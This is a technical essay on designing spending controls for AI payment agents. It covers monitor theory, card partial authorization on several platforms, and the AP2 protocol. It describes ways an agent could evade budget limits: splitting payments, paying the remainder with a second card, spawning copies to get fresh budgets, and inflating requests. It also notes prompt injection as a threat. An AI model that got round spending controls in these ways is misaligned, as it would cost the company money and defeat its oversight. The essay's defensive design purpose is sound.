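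The budget has to be checked before a payment is sent. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, quote a similar example about email. A monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should never have sent it, because other people have to receive the message before they can reply. A payment also has to reach other people before they can respond to it.

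Some spending never passes through the control. A supplier may renew a $40 subscription by charging the company's card directly, and the control detects the charge only afterwards. Khoury and Hallé call such actions observable, because a monitor can detect them but cannot block or add them. If the company knows the renewal is coming, the control can reserve $40 in advance, which lowers the permitted amount from $360 to $320.

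### Small payments that add up to a large one

An agent whose only limit is $500 per payment can split a $600 bill in two or move $5,000 in ten payments. It need not be trying to evade the limit, since splitting a refused bill may look like a sensible way to finish the task.

In work on the theory of monitors, Ligatti and colleagues let a designer declare that different sequences of actions have the same meaning, such as closing a file once and closing it twice. A policy must then treat equivalent sequences alike. If a company regards two $300 payments to a supplier as equivalent to one $600 payment, a $500 per-payment cap breaks this requirement because it rejects the single payment and accepts the pair. A limit of $500 per supplier per month satisfies the requirement because it limits only the total.

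A cumulative limit will also stop some legitimate payments. A supplier may send two unrelated $300 invoices in the same month, and the second would exceed the limit. The company could set the monthly limit per supplier at $1,000 and keep the $500 cap on single payments. An agent could still get around the cap by splitting a $600 bill, but not a $5,000 one. The monthly limit should be the amount the company can afford to lose if every payment is wrong, while the cap on single payments limits the loss from any one mistake.

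### Time windows and shared budgets

If the limit resets each calendar month, an agent can spend $2,000 on 31 May and another $2,000 on 1 June. A rolling window prevents this by counting everything from the past 30 days, but it is harder for people to follow because old payments drop out of the total day by day. A company that wants its limits to match its accounts can keep calendar months and add a daily limit. The control also needs a fixed time zone and a rule for payments approved in one month and settled in the next. It makes sense to count a payment in the month when the control approved it, since settlement dates depend on the banks.

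Ten agents with separate $2,000 budgets can spend $20,000. If the company means to spend a total of $2,000, all ten must share one budget record. Any agents they start must share it too; otherwise, an agent could get a new budget by launching a copy of itself. Budgets can also be nested. If an agent has $900 left, its team has $360 and the company has $5,000, the permitted amount is $360. The control must then reserve the grant in all three budgets or in none.

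Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget means they don't have to coordinate, but it can block a payment that the total budget would cover. If ten agents get $200 each, none of them can pay a $360 bill, even when the whole $2,000 is unspent.

### Refunds and expired reservations

Whether a refund should restore the budget depends on what the budget is for. If the company wants to limit its net costs, the control can add a $100 refund back to the budget once the money arrives, but not when the seller only promises it. If the budget is also meant to limit the damage from a faulty agent, restoring the money is riskier, because an agent stuck in a loop of buying and returning goods could continue all month, paying a fee each time.

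The control should also credit a refund to the month of the original purchase. If it credits a $100 refund for a May purchase to June instead, the agent can pay out $2,100 in June under a $2,000 monthly limit.

Reservations need an end date, because an agent may abandon a purchase and leave the money reserved. But a timer alone can release money that the company still owes. Suppose the $160 reservation is for a hotel, and the control drops it after a day. The budget appears to have $520 left, and another agent gets a $500 payment approved. When the hotel charges its $160, spending reaches $2,140. Before releasing an old reservation, the control should confirm with the payment service that the payment failed or was cancelled. If it can't confirm this, it can leave the money reserved and alert someone.

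### Requests with several adjustable fields

Unlike a single amount, some requests can be reduced in several ways. Suppose an agent requests a ten-day advertisement at $60 a day, which costs $600, and the permitted amount is $360. The control could shorten the campaign, lower the daily spending, or do both.

One method is to choose the nearest permitted action. Let a be the requested action, S the set of permitted actions, and D(a, b) a measure of how far b is from a. The nearest permitted action is the b in S that minimizes D(a, b). Somebody has to choose D, so the method is less objective than it sounds.

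The table compares three versions of the advertisement, each costing $360. The first distance is the change in daily dollars plus the change in days. The second is the same sum, but with money measured in hundreds of dollars. The third is the sum of the squares of the two changes, each expressed as a fraction of the original figure.

| Permitted version | Dollars plus days | Hundreds of dollars plus days | Squared fractions |
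|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $60 a day for 6 days | 4 | 4 | 0.16 |
| $45 a day for 8 days | 17 | 2.15 | 0.1025 |
| $36 a day for 10 days | 24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Each version is the nearest under one of the three distances. The first two distances differ only in the unit of money. Using fractions removes that problem, since a 40% cut is the same in dollars or cents, but it still treats cutting the days by 40% as equally bad as cutting the daily spending by 40%. If the advertisement is for a ten-day sale, the company probably wants all ten days. But if the website won't show an advertisement for less than $50 a day, only the six-day version works.

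Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, propose a design that keeps this choice separate from the limits. The first stage generates a version for each change the control may make. A filter then removes the versions that break the policy, and the last stage ranks the rest and picks the top one. A builder could use one ranking for advertisements and another for machine rental without changing the filter. Taleb and colleagues also object to giving each kind of change a fixed penalty, because a change's value can depend on the context.

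For most tools, a builder doesn't need a full ranking. The request can name the field to cut ("keep $60 a day and run for fewer days"), so there is again only one amount to reduce.

### Changing the payee or the product

A distance can compare any two actions, even unrelated ones. For example, if an agent asks to pay a supplier that isn't on the approved list, a control that compared account numbers digit by digit could find the closest approved account and send the money there. The payment would obey every limit but go to an unrelated recipient.

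Formal models don't rule this out. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) describes monitors that can suppress, insert or replace actions. One of its examples redirects every request to a different port, a numbered connection point on a computer. In the paper's notation, cutting a payment from $600 to $360 is the same operation as that redirection, because both replace one action with another.

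The builder divides the fields of a request into those that may shrink and those that must stay the same. Amount, quantity and duration can usually shrink, while payee, account, product, currency and invoice number must not change. The granted action counts as a reduction only if it matches the request exactly in the fixed fields and is no larger in any of the others. For example, a $600 payment can be reduced to $360 only if the money still goes to the same supplier.

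Substituting a cheaper product is a harder case because it can look like a helpful saving. If an agent asks for a $600 laptop and the control orders a $350 one, the company spends less but may get a machine that can't run its software. The substitute is a new purchase, and whoever wanted the laptop should decide whether to make it. The control can return the request and let the agent propose the cheaper model.

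### What edit automata guarantee

Ligatti and colleagues classify monitors by how they can edit a program's actions. A truncation automaton can only stop the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can add actions or stop the program, and an edit automaton can do all three.

One of their examples is close to a reduction. A system operator publishes a rule that programs may use a resource up to twice before releasing it, then discovers that the system can handle only one use. A suppression automaton drops the second use and still lets the program release the resource, whereas a truncation automaton has to stop the program at the second use, so the program never releases it.

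Soundness requires the output to be valid, and transparency requires valid input to keep its meaning. Neither specifies how a monitor should correct a sequence that breaks the policy, as in the $600 invoice example. Taleb and colleagues point out that the monitor may even replace such a sequence with an unrelated valid one. They give the example of a program that reads a secret file and then sends data without first making a required log entry. A monitor could make the sequence comply by stopping the program before it sends anything, adding the log entry, dropping the read or dropping the send.

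The choice affects later payments too. Suppose a budget has $700 left and an agent asks to pay $300, $300, $300 and $50, in that order. Three monitors could respond as follows.

| Response to the third request | Payments made | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Stop everything | $300, $300 | $600 |
| Refuse that request only | $300, $300, $50 | $650 |
| Reduce it | $300, $300, $100 | $700 |

All three monitors are sound, and all three would leave the payments unchanged if they fitted the budget. Stopping everything resembles the behavior Bielova and Massacci found in edit automata built by a general method, which output only the longest valid beginning of a bad sequence. Reducing the third payment uses up the budget, so the $50 bill goes unpaid, whereas refusing the third payment would have left enough money for it. A builder who expects small, important bills late in the month may want to reserve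 money for them or prevent reductions from using the last part of the budget.

Ligatti and colleagues also prove a result about safety properties, which are rules whose violations no later action can repair, such as "Never exceed $2,000 in total payments." Suppose the agent may propose any sequence of actions, and the monitor must forward each valid action before it looks at the next, as it must when the agent is waiting for an answer. A control that can only stop the agent can then enforce every safety property, and the power to suppress or insert actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any additional rules. Reducing payments therefore adds no protection to a spending limit, and the only reason to do it is that the smaller payment may be useful.

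The result doesn't apply to a rule that can be broken and then met again after a refund. "Net spending must be within $2,000 at the end of the month" isn't a safety property, because a $100 refund can bring a $2,100 total back within the limit. A control that must answer each request immediately can't enforce exactly that rule, since the refund may not come. It can enforce the stricter rule that spending must never exceed $2,000.

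A reduction also requires more access than a refusal. Khoury and Hallé sort actions by whether a monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both or only observe them. To replace a $600 payment with a $360 one, the control has to block the first and create the second. If the agent signs its payment requests with a key that the control doesn't have, the control can block the $600 request but can't produce a valid one for $360. It would have to ask the agent to sign a new request for the smaller amount.

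The calculation assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action. If the agent has a second card that bypasses the gateway, the monitor may be unable to enforce the limit. Ligatti and colleagues warn of this problem in general terms for programs with direct access to a device.

### Predictability

In *Iterative enforcement by suppression*, Bielova and Massacci (2012) return to this gap in soundness and transparency and propose a third requirement, predictability, which resembles continuity in calculus. If a sequence differs only slightly from a valid one, the monitor's output should also be close to that valid sequence. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) summarizes the effect of predictability as an upper limit on how many changes a monitor may make to correct an invalid sequence.

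Predictability rules out some responses, such as cancelling a month of valid payments because the last one was a dollar too large. Whether it favours reducing or refusing a single payment depends on how we measure the distance between the request and the response. Suppose an agent asks to pay $501 under a $500 limit. Measured in dollars, reduction looks far more predictable, because it changes the payment by $1 while refusal changes it by $501. Measured in edits, refusal looks more predictable, because it takes one suppression while reduction takes a suppression and an insertion. The number of edits is also the same whether the payment is cut to $500 or to $1.

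A builder who wants predictable payments should therefore measure changes in money and set a maximum cut, such as 20%. Under that rule, the control could reduce a $600 request to $500 but not to $360, where it would have to refuse or ask instead. Anyone reading the accounts would then know that a reduced payment was at least 80% of the original request. But even a $1 cut can make a payment useless, as it would for the hotel booking.

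### Shields and action projection

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning study programs that learn by trial and error while obeying safety rules. They have developed two related ways to correct a proposed action before it runs.

A shield uses a safety rule and a model of what can happen next. It blocks an action that could make breaking the rule unavoidable later, even if the action itself is within the limits. Suppose $360 is left in the budget and an agent proposes a $200 deposit on equipment, with another $300 due next week under the contract. The deposit passes every step of the calculation above, but a shield whose model includes the second payment would block it, because the company would later have to break either its budget or the contract. A simpler control can get the same protection by treating the deposit as a $500 commitment.

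If the model is right and the shield can block every dangerous action, the rule always holds. The guarantee fails if the model leaves something out, such as a cancellation fee or a second agent spending from the same budget. A shield also may not find a useful replacement for a blocked action. Some shields choose the replacement themselves, while others give the program a list of safe actions before it decides. For payments, with the second kind, the agent would know it has $360 before asking for $600, so it could plan a $360 purchase or leave the money for something else.

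Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, often by minimizing the squared distance between them. For a single amount with an upper limit, the nearest safe amount is the smaller of the request and the limit, so the $600 request becomes $360. The basic calculation in this section is therefore a projection with a minimum acceptable amount added. With several fields, projection has the same problem as the advertisement example.

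Projection guarantees that the new action satisfies the limits as the builder wrote them, and that no permitted action is closer to the original under the chosen distance. It suits a robot arm fairly well because moving the arm a little more slowly usually has nearly the same effect, and the controller can correct the movement again a fraction of a second later. A part payment for the hotel booking does not have nearly the same effect as full payment, and the agent cannot correct it a moment later.

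Projection can also encourage inflated requests. Unless a separate check stops very large amounts, requests for $600, $6,000 and $60,000 all become $360. An agent that learns this has little reason to work out how much it needs. It may ask for too much every time, which would use up the budget without breaking any limit. The control should record the requested amount next to the granted one, so that someone can notice when an agent that used to ask for $400 starts asking for $4,000.

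## Partial approval of card payments

The supplier's system sets the amount of a card payment, so the issuer can reduce it only in its reply. Card networks have a standard reply for this, called partial authorization, but they built it for shoppers who run short of money. According to Visa's 2017 guide for merchants, Visa's version dates from 2005, and US merchants received more than 140 million of these approvals in the year to October 2016.

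### One payment, message by message

Stripe's *Partial authorization* describes a payment in which an online merchant requests $100 and the issuer approves $70. The buyer could be an agent whose debit card has $70 left.

The merchant first signals that it can accept less than it requests. With Stripe, it sets an option called `request_partial_authorization` to `if_available`. In a message on Visa's network, the signal is the digit 1 in field 60.10, which indicates to the issuer that the merchant can handle split tender (payment for one purchase through two or more methods). Without the signal, the issuer should approve the full $100 or decline. One of Stripe's test cards approves 70% of any amount if the merchant has turned the option on, and otherwise declines for insufficient funds.

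The issuer finds only $70 in the account, so it replies with response code 10 (partial approval) and puts $70 in the amount field. Visa's format repeats the original $100 in a separate field so that the merchant can see both figures. The issuer holds the $70, as it would after an ordinary approval.

The merchant now asks the buyer for the remaining $30 of the $100. If the buyer pays with a second card, the merchant captures $70 from the first and $30 from the second. If the buyer doesn't pay the $30, the merchant sends a reversal, and the issuer releases the $70.

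An online merchant using Adyen, a payment company, can instead capture the $70 without collecting the rest, or try the same card again later if the merchant has stored its details. Keeping part of the price makes sense for some sales. Ecommpay's *Processing purchases with partial approval* gives the examples of a customer topping up an account balance and a booking where the customer can pay the rest when the service takes place.

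A merchant can also set a minimum and cancel the payment if the approved amount is below it, as Adyen suggests. Centrobill, a payment processor, can do this for the merchant, according to its *Partial approvals*. The merchant attaches conditions to its request, and if the available amount doesn't meet them, Centrobill declines the payment and charges nothing.

These minimums protect the seller. The messages have no field for the minimum amount the buyer would accept, so an issuer can approve $500 of a $600 hotel bill without knowing what happens to a guest who pays only $500. This hardly matters at a till, because the shopper is present and can cancel the sale.

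### Rules for the smaller amount

The merchant may capture at most $70. Valitor's *Partial authorizations*, a processor's guide for merchants, states that the approved amount settles, whatever the merchant requested. This limit is stricter than for some ordinary approvals, which let a merchant capture a little extra for a tip or shipping. Stripe blocks any capture above a partially approved amount because of network restrictions. Under Visa's guide, the tip allowance and the 15% shipping allowance also don't apply to partial approvals. If the delivery charge turns out $8 higher than expected, the merchant has to collect the $8 some other way.

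A company can use this strictness to enforce a spending cap. According to Lithic's *Partial Approval*, written for companies that issue cards through Lithic's platform, restaurants normally have a 20% margin above the approved amount, so an ordinary approval for a $500 dinner can become a $600 charge. If the issuer instead sends a partial approval for the full $500 requested, the margin no longer applies and the issuer can dispute anything above $500. This works only if the restaurant's terminal supports partial approvals.

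An issuer can also return code 10 with an approved amount of zero. Valitor tells merchants to treat this as a decline. A program that checks only the code would treat the order as partly paid when nothing had been paid.

If the buyer rejects the partial approval, the merchant must reverse the $70 that the issuer approved, so a program that reuses the $100 from its original request sends the wrong amount. According to Visa's guide, if the buyer pays in full and later returns the goods, the merchant should credit $70 to the first card and refund the other $30 under its own returns policy.

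An issuer can also partially approve an increase to a payment it has already approved. In another of Stripe's examples, an issuer approves $100, the merchant asks to raise the total to $150, and the issuer approves a total of only $135. Hotels often request such increases for room service or cleaning. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, the original approval stands if the issuer declines an increase altogether. A company whose agent books hotels therefore has to check each increase against the budget, as well as the first request.

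### When the merchant can't accept less

If an issuer sends a partial approval to a merchant that doesn't support it, the payment is usually declined, as happens on Lithic's platform. Lithic says terminals that read physical cards tend to support partial approvals, while online merchants tend not to. Agents mostly buy online, so lack of merchant support is probably the biggest practical obstacle for them.

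Even merchants that want to accept partial authorization face restrictions. Stripe offers it only for online card payments and only on one of its pricing plans. As of May 2024, Stripe reported that American Express allowed it only on debit and prepaid cards, and not for recurring or cross-border payments. Adyen supports it online for Visa and Mastercard, but merchants have to ask Adyen's support team to turn it on.

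PayJunction's *What is a "10" Partial Approval decline code?* explains that the US payment processor can't use partial approvals and automatically declines them, but the bank may still be holding the money it approved. PayJunction advises the customer to phone the bank, explain that the merchant's system declined the partial approval, have the funds released, and ask exactly how much is available. The merchant can then charge that amount and collect the rest separately.

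Suppose an agent has $70 on its card and a merchant requests $100. The bank approves and holds $70, but the processor reports a decline. The agent then tries a $70 purchase, which also fails because the bank has nothing left to approve until it releases the hold. The agent sees both declines but not the hold, and it may have no way to phone the bank. The company's control should keep the $70 reserved in its own budget until the bank confirms the release.

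### A low balance and a broken spending rule

The agent in these examples does not have enough money for the payment. The company with the $600 invoice may have $5,000 in its account but a rule that no payment can exceed $500. In both cases the permitted amount is smaller than the request, but card-issuing platforms treat the two cases differently.

According to their documentation, all four platforms compared here decline a payment that breaks a spending control. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* covers the limits a company can set on cards it issues through Stripe. A purchase that breaks any of these limits fails, and when limits overlap, Stripe applies the strictest. Marqeta checks each payment against every control on the user and declines it if it violates any of them. Adyen's *Payment authorisation* describes the same result for payments that break a company's transaction rules.

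Lithic's *Spend Limits* has a good example. A card has a monthly limit of $1,000. The cardholder makes a $900 purchase, gets a full refund, and then tries to spend $900 again. Lithic doesn't count refunds toward this kind of limit, so only $100 remains. It declines the second purchase and doesn't offer the $100. (Marqeta would restore the refunded $900 to the limit, so builders can't assume that platforms count spending the same way.)

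Platforms vary more when the balance is too low to cover a payment. If a company has Lithic check card balances, Lithic approves the available amount, provided the merchant can accept a partial payment. Marqeta (2025) describes a setting that does the same, and without it the payment fails. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, Stripe declines the whole payment if the company's balance is too low. Adyen does too.

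The platform can use a callback to send the payment's details to the company's server, which replies within seconds with a decision, so the server can act as the enforcement point for the card. The reply can sometimes set a lower amount. In Marqeta's example, the server approves $50 of a $100 request. A field in the request shows whether the merchant can accept less, and if it can't, the server must approve everything or nothing. Lithic's *Auth Stream Access (ASA)* and Stripe impose the same condition. Adyen's *Use relayed authorisation* gives only two decisions, "Authorised" and "Refused", and no field for a lower amount.

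| Platform | Payment breaks a spending control | Too little money | When the callback may approve less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Declines | Declines | The merchant supports it |
| Lithic | Declines | Approves the available balance if the company uses Lithic's balance checks and the merchant supports it | The merchant supports it |
| Marqeta | Declines | Approves the available balance if the company has turned this on | The merchant supports it |
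| Adyen | Refuses | Refuses | No option in the documentation |

Lithic doesn't allow partial approval for ATM withdrawals or purchases with cashback. Stripe allows it for purchases with cashback, but the approved amount must include all of the cash.

Stripe, Lithic and Adyen all run spending controls first and contact the company's server only if the payment passes. If the card has a $500 limit, the server never receives a $600 request, so it can't approve $500 instead. To approve part of the payment, the company would need to raise the card's limit to, say, $1,000 and have the server enforce the $500 rule. But a bug in the server's code can then let through a payment of up to $1,000, which may be too much risk for a small reduction in declined invoices.

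A callback also leaves no time to ask a person. Stripe and Adyen wait two seconds for a reply, while Lithic waits six and recommends answering within three. Anyone who might approve the full $600 has to do so before the agent reaches the checkout. The company should also decide what happens if its server is down. Stripe and Adyen let it choose automatic approval or refusal, and approval would let the whole $600 through. Lithic declines the payment if it gets no answer in time. Lithic may send the same request twice after a connection problem, so the server has to recognize the repeat and reserve the money only once.

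The platform's own controls are approximate. Stripe's spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, so two agents can spend the same money. Tips and fees added later can also push a card over its limit. The budget record described earlier, with its reservations, is still necessary even if every card has a limit.

Split tender is meant for cards that are short of money, but it can also let an agent get around a spending cap. If a company caps each purchase at $500 and partially approves a $600 payment, the agent can pay the other $100 with a second card. The merchant receives the same code 10 as it would if the first card were short of money, so its checkout will ask for another card. A company that approves $500 through a callback should therefore count all card payments for the same invoice together. If it can't match them, declining the $600 is safer.

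A decline can at least give the company a reason. Lithic returns `CARD_SPEND_LIMIT_EXCEEDED` when a card has reached its limit. Marqeta uses one code when a single payment is too large and another when the weekly or monthly total is. The merchant's checkout page may show only "card declined", but an agent that receives the specific reason can ask for approval instead of looking for another card.

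### Fuel pumps

At a fuel pump, a driver presents a card before anybody knows the price. The pump sends the issuer a $1 request, called a status check. An ordinary approval doesn't limit the driver to $1 of fuel. Stripe holds $100 by default to cover the unknown price and corrects the amount once the driver has finished. According to Lithic, the networks' limits for disputing fuel charges are $125 or $350. A company that wants a driver to spend at most $50 could pay much more.

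If the pump supports partial approval, the issuer can reply with $50. Under Visa's guide, the station should program the pump to stop at that value and then charge for the fuel pumped, so a driver who pumps $43 of fuel pays $43. If the driver leaves without pumping any fuel, the station reverses the approval. If the pump doesn't support partial approval, a company using Stripe has to accept the network's default amount or decline, and Stripe ignores any other amount the company sends.

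The $50 approval is larger than the $1 request, which Lithic allows only for fuel. The $50 is a ceiling rather than a reduced payment, because the issuer sets it before the price is known. This ceiling works unusually well because the pump can stop at almost any amount.

Marqeta lets a company choose whether its cards can receive partial approvals when funds are short. Since September 2025, fuel has been an exception, and Marqeta always gives a partial approval at a pump that supports one. Marqeta's guide to spending controls warns that the final fuel charge can still exceed both the first approval and the company's limit.

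Who pays for any excess depends on whether the approval was partial. After a partial approval for $50, a station that lets the pump run to $60 can collect only $50 and would probably have to cover the other $10. After an ordinary approval, the card's issuer has to accept charges up to the network's limit, and normally passes them on to the company.

### Health cards and WIC

Fuel approvals limit only the amount. Some US benefit cards also limit what the money can buy, so the shop has to check each item in the basket.

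Many American employers offer flexible spending accounts, which hold untaxed money for medical costs, with cards for spending it. At a participating pharmacy or supermarket, the till compares each product's code with a list of eligible goods and requests payment from the card only for those on the list. If a basket contains $35 of medicine and $25 of snacks, the card can pay no more than $35. The shopper pays for the snacks another way or puts them back.

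A low balance can reduce the payment further. If the account has $20 left and the issuer approves that much, the shopper owes the remaining $40. The shop gets its full price either way because the shopper pays the difference.

Some pharmacies that sell almost entirely medical goods don't have to use the item check, and the employee may need to send in receipts and repay the account for anything ineligible. Health savings accounts, another common type, belong to the employee, who can spend the money on anything but owes income tax and often a penalty on non-medical purchases. An agent paying from a health savings account could have every payment approved in full and still leave its user with a tax bill.

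WIC, the Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children, pays for food for low-income families with young children. Most WIC benefits are quantities of food, so a family's card might hold a gallon of milk and 36 ounces of cereal for the month. The till checks whether the state allows each product and whether the family has enough of that benefit left.

The state also sets a not-to-exceed price for each item, which is the most it will pay the shop. If a box of cereal costs $6.20 and the not-to-exceed price is $5.50, the program pays $5.50 and the family takes the whole box home. The shop loses the other 70 cents because federal rules prohibit it from charging the family. The fruit and vegetable benefit works differently because it is a dollar amount. If a family has $26 and chooses $30 of produce, the family can pay the extra $4.

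The shop accepts less for the cereal because it agreed to the program's terms when it joined. A supplier that receives $500 for a $600 invoice has usually made no such agreement, so the company can't expect to get the full order for $500.

Approval by item also avoids a problem with ordinary card payments. For the earlier invoice for a $350 item and a $250 item, the supplier's card request would normally contain only the $600 total, so the issuer couldn't pay for just one of them. A company that wanted only the $350 item would have to change the order before the agent paid.

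### What an agent needs when nobody is watching

A shopper who learns at the till that $30 is still due can pay it in cash or cancel the purchase, but an agent can do neither unless someone has prepared it for this situation.

First, the agent needs a second payment method and permission to use it. The merchant's checkout must accept two methods for one order, and the company must count both payments toward the same limits. Single-use cards, which some issuers offer for agents, can make this harder. If such a card closes after its first charge, and that charge covers only $70 of a $100 order, the agent needs a new card for the remaining $30. The system that issues the new card should check why the first one didn't cover the full order.

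The agent also needs a way to tell the merchant that it doesn't want the partial payment, because only the merchant can send the reversal. It has to do this quickly, before the merchant captures the payment. Adyen's *Partial authorizations*, a guide for shops with card terminals, recommends delaying the capture so that a customer can change their mind without needing a refund. Stripe recommends that the merchant review the amount before capturing it, but also lets merchants capture automatically. If they do, the merchant takes the $70 before the agent can object, and the agent may not know in advance which method a merchant uses.

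The safest course for an all-or-nothing purchase is to prevent a partial approval. A company that uses a callback can decline any payment it wouldn't approve in full. It should also check that the card has enough money before the agent pays, because some platforms automatically approve whatever balance is available. An agent with no second payment method and no reliable way to cancel is better off with a decline, even for many purchases that could be divided.

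Finally, the agent has to know that the order isn't fully paid, which people can miss too. In Adyen's example, a shop requests €25.99 and the issuer approves €10. The terminal shows an approval and a warning about the amount, but staff may overlook the warning and let the shopper leave. Adyen therefore tells shops to have their own systems alert staff to the unpaid €15.99.

Software can make the same mistake more easily, because payment records often label a partial approval as a success. A record from Gr4vy, which connects merchants to several payment processors, has the status `authorization_succeeded` even though the issuer approved only $50 of $100. In Stripe's example, the payment's final status is `succeeded`, and its main amount has changed from $100 to $70. A program that compares this amount with the money received will find that they match and treat the purchase as paid in full.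 To detect the shortfall, the program has to compare `amount_requested` in the card details, which is still $100, with `amount_authorized`.

The buyer's agent may not see the merchant's record, only a checkout page with the word "approved". If the company reduced the payment through its own callback, it already has both figures and can give them to the agent directly. It should include the order number. Adyen recommends that shops label linked payments with the order number and a sequence number, such as "Order12345-1" and "Order12345-2", so that the accounts show that the €10 and the €15.99 belong to one sale.

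## Spending limits in agent payment protocols

A card issuer can approve $70 of a $100 request. The newer protocols for purchases by agents generally don't support partial approval. The user signs a limit in advance, and if a purchase would exceed it, the payment fails. The agent then has to put together a smaller purchase or ask the user.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, defines these limits in particular detail. Google later donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, and released version 0.2 at the same time. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still describes that version. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent. This work was still under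 way in September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. Developers building on AP2 now have to use version 0.2 and should expect it to change.

Many pages about AP2 use mandate names from before v0.2. For example, PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an "intent mandate" that sets rules for buying concert tickets and a "cart mandate" that the agent generates later. These correspond roughly to what AP2 now calls open and closed checkout mandates.

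### Open and closed mandates

Suppose a user wants an agent to spend at most $200 on a tent and a camping stove while she is at work. Before she leaves, the agent drafts two open mandates. The open checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and from which merchants. The open payment mandate states how much it may pay, to whom, and with which card. Ordinary software shows her both mandates on a screen, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so using it requires the agent's matching private key.

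Once the agent has filled a basket, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the total price. The agent signs two closed mandates for that checkout, a payment mandate and a checkout mandate. It sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the user's card. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks the purchase and has its payment processor take the money. If the user is present at checkout, she can sign the closed mandates herself.

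AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all of these checks to run in deterministic code, even when a language model handles other parts of the merchant's or wallet's work. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an outsider's text makes a language model follow new instructions, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A misleading product page might still lead an agent to choose a bad tent, but the limits keep the loss within what the user approved.

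The table shows the limits that matter most for an over-limit request.

| Constraint | What it limits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of one payment | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Budget | The total of several payments | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Agent recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent may pay | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
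| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Allowed merchants | Where the agent may shop | Merchant |
| Line items | Which products the agent must buy, and how many | Merchant |

The merchant's payment processor also verifies the payment mandate when it arrives with the token. Other constraints can limit the card and the payment date. A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed, so a merchant with old software can't ignore a new kind of limit.

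This arrangement protects privacy by hiding the basket from the wallet and the spending limit from the merchant. A merchant that knew about the $200 limit might have less reason to offer a tent for $150. But neither verifier has enough information to choose a good reduction. The wallet can detect that a payment is $40 too large, but it can't determine which item the user could do without.

### Budgets, repeated payments and units

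In the sample that accompanies AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user sets a $200 limit and the agent buys sneakers for $199. The limit applies to the final amount, so a $5 delivery charge would have made the payment fail.

When an agent may use the same mandate repeatedly, a budget limits the total it can spend. Suppose the user allows $200 per payment and $1,000 overall, and the agent makes five payments of $185, leaving $75 in the budget. A sixth payment of $185 is within the per-payment limit but would bring the total to $1,110, so the wallet refuses the whole payment instead of reducing it to $75.

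The budget rule adds each approved payment to the total and has no step for subtracting a refund. If the merchant takes back one of the $185 purchases, the user gets her money back, but a verifier that follows the rule literally can still approve only $75 more. This is inconvenient for an honest agent, but it stops one that keeps buying and returning things.

The recurrence constraint sets a frequency, such as monthly, and optionally a maximum number of payments. The check passes if the "current occurrences" don't exceed the maximum, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that count includes the payment being checked. A verifier that counts only past payments would allow a thirteenth payment when the maximum is twelve. For a $40 monthly coffee delivery, adding a $480 budget would prevent the extra payment however the verifier counts.

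AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents and writes $200 as 20000 in its full sample, but a shorter example has a maximum of 100.50, which can only be dollars. The budget's maximum is defined only as a "number", with 1000.00 as the example. If an agent's software writes a $1,000 budget as 1000 and the wallet reads it as cents, the user gets a $10 budget and soon notices. If the software writes 100000 and the wallet reads it as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. Until the specification makes the units clear, a builder should test a payment just above the intended limit with every wallet the agent uses.

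### Why a verifier can't lower the amount

A closed payment mandate contains an exact amount and a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a document, and changing even one cent in the checkout produces a different code.

Say the tent costs $185 and the stove $55. The wallet receives a payment mandate for $240 with a $200 maximum. If the wallet changed the amount to $200, the agent's signature would no longer match, and the wallet doesn't have the agent's key to sign again. The agent could sign a new payment mandate for $200, but the hash would still identify the $240 checkout for both items, and the merchant hasn't offered anything for $200.

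With a bank transfer, a company's spending control can reduce a $600 invoice payment to $500 without asking the supplier. AP2 doesn't allow such a reduction unless the merchant first agrees to a new purchase. This restriction is sensible for shopping, because paying $200 toward a $240 basket would leave the user with a partly paid order and the merchant with no instruction about what to ship.

When a check fails, the wallet returns a payment receipt with an error, or the merchant returns a checkout receipt with one. AP2 defines four error codes. The natural code for a payment plainly over the limit is `invalid_mandate`, which applies when a mandate doesn't authorize the requested action. This error is terminal, so resending the same mandate won't help. `unresolved_constraint` applies when the verifier can't determine whether the purchase meets a constraint. The merchant or wallet can use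 this code to ask the user to return, and she can then approve the finished checkout directly, even for $240.

A verifier could also apply "unable to verify" to the $240 payment, since it can't confirm that $240 is within the $200 limit. Only one of the two codes prompts the agent to ask the user, but the agent's software shouldn't depend on which code the verifier chooses. It has the limit and the price, so it can ask the user itself whenever the whole basket is worth an interruption.

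None of the codes includes the permitted amount. A receipt may contain a written description of the error, but an agent that has spent part of a budget should keep its own record of what remains.

The payment receipt also has no amount field, and its status can only be success or error. If the card issuer approves only $70 of the $240 payment because the account lacks funds, the standard receipt can't show that the merchant received the smaller amount. AP2 lets the parties add fields to a receipt, but unless they have done so, a merchant would be wise not to request partial authorization for these purchases.

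### Replacing a $240 basket with a $185 one

To stay within $200, the agent has to go back a step and change the basket:

1. The agent's software compares the $240 total with the $200 maximum before signing. If it signs anyway, the wallet rejects the payment and returns an error receipt.
2. The agent removes the $55 stove and asks the merchant for a new checkout.
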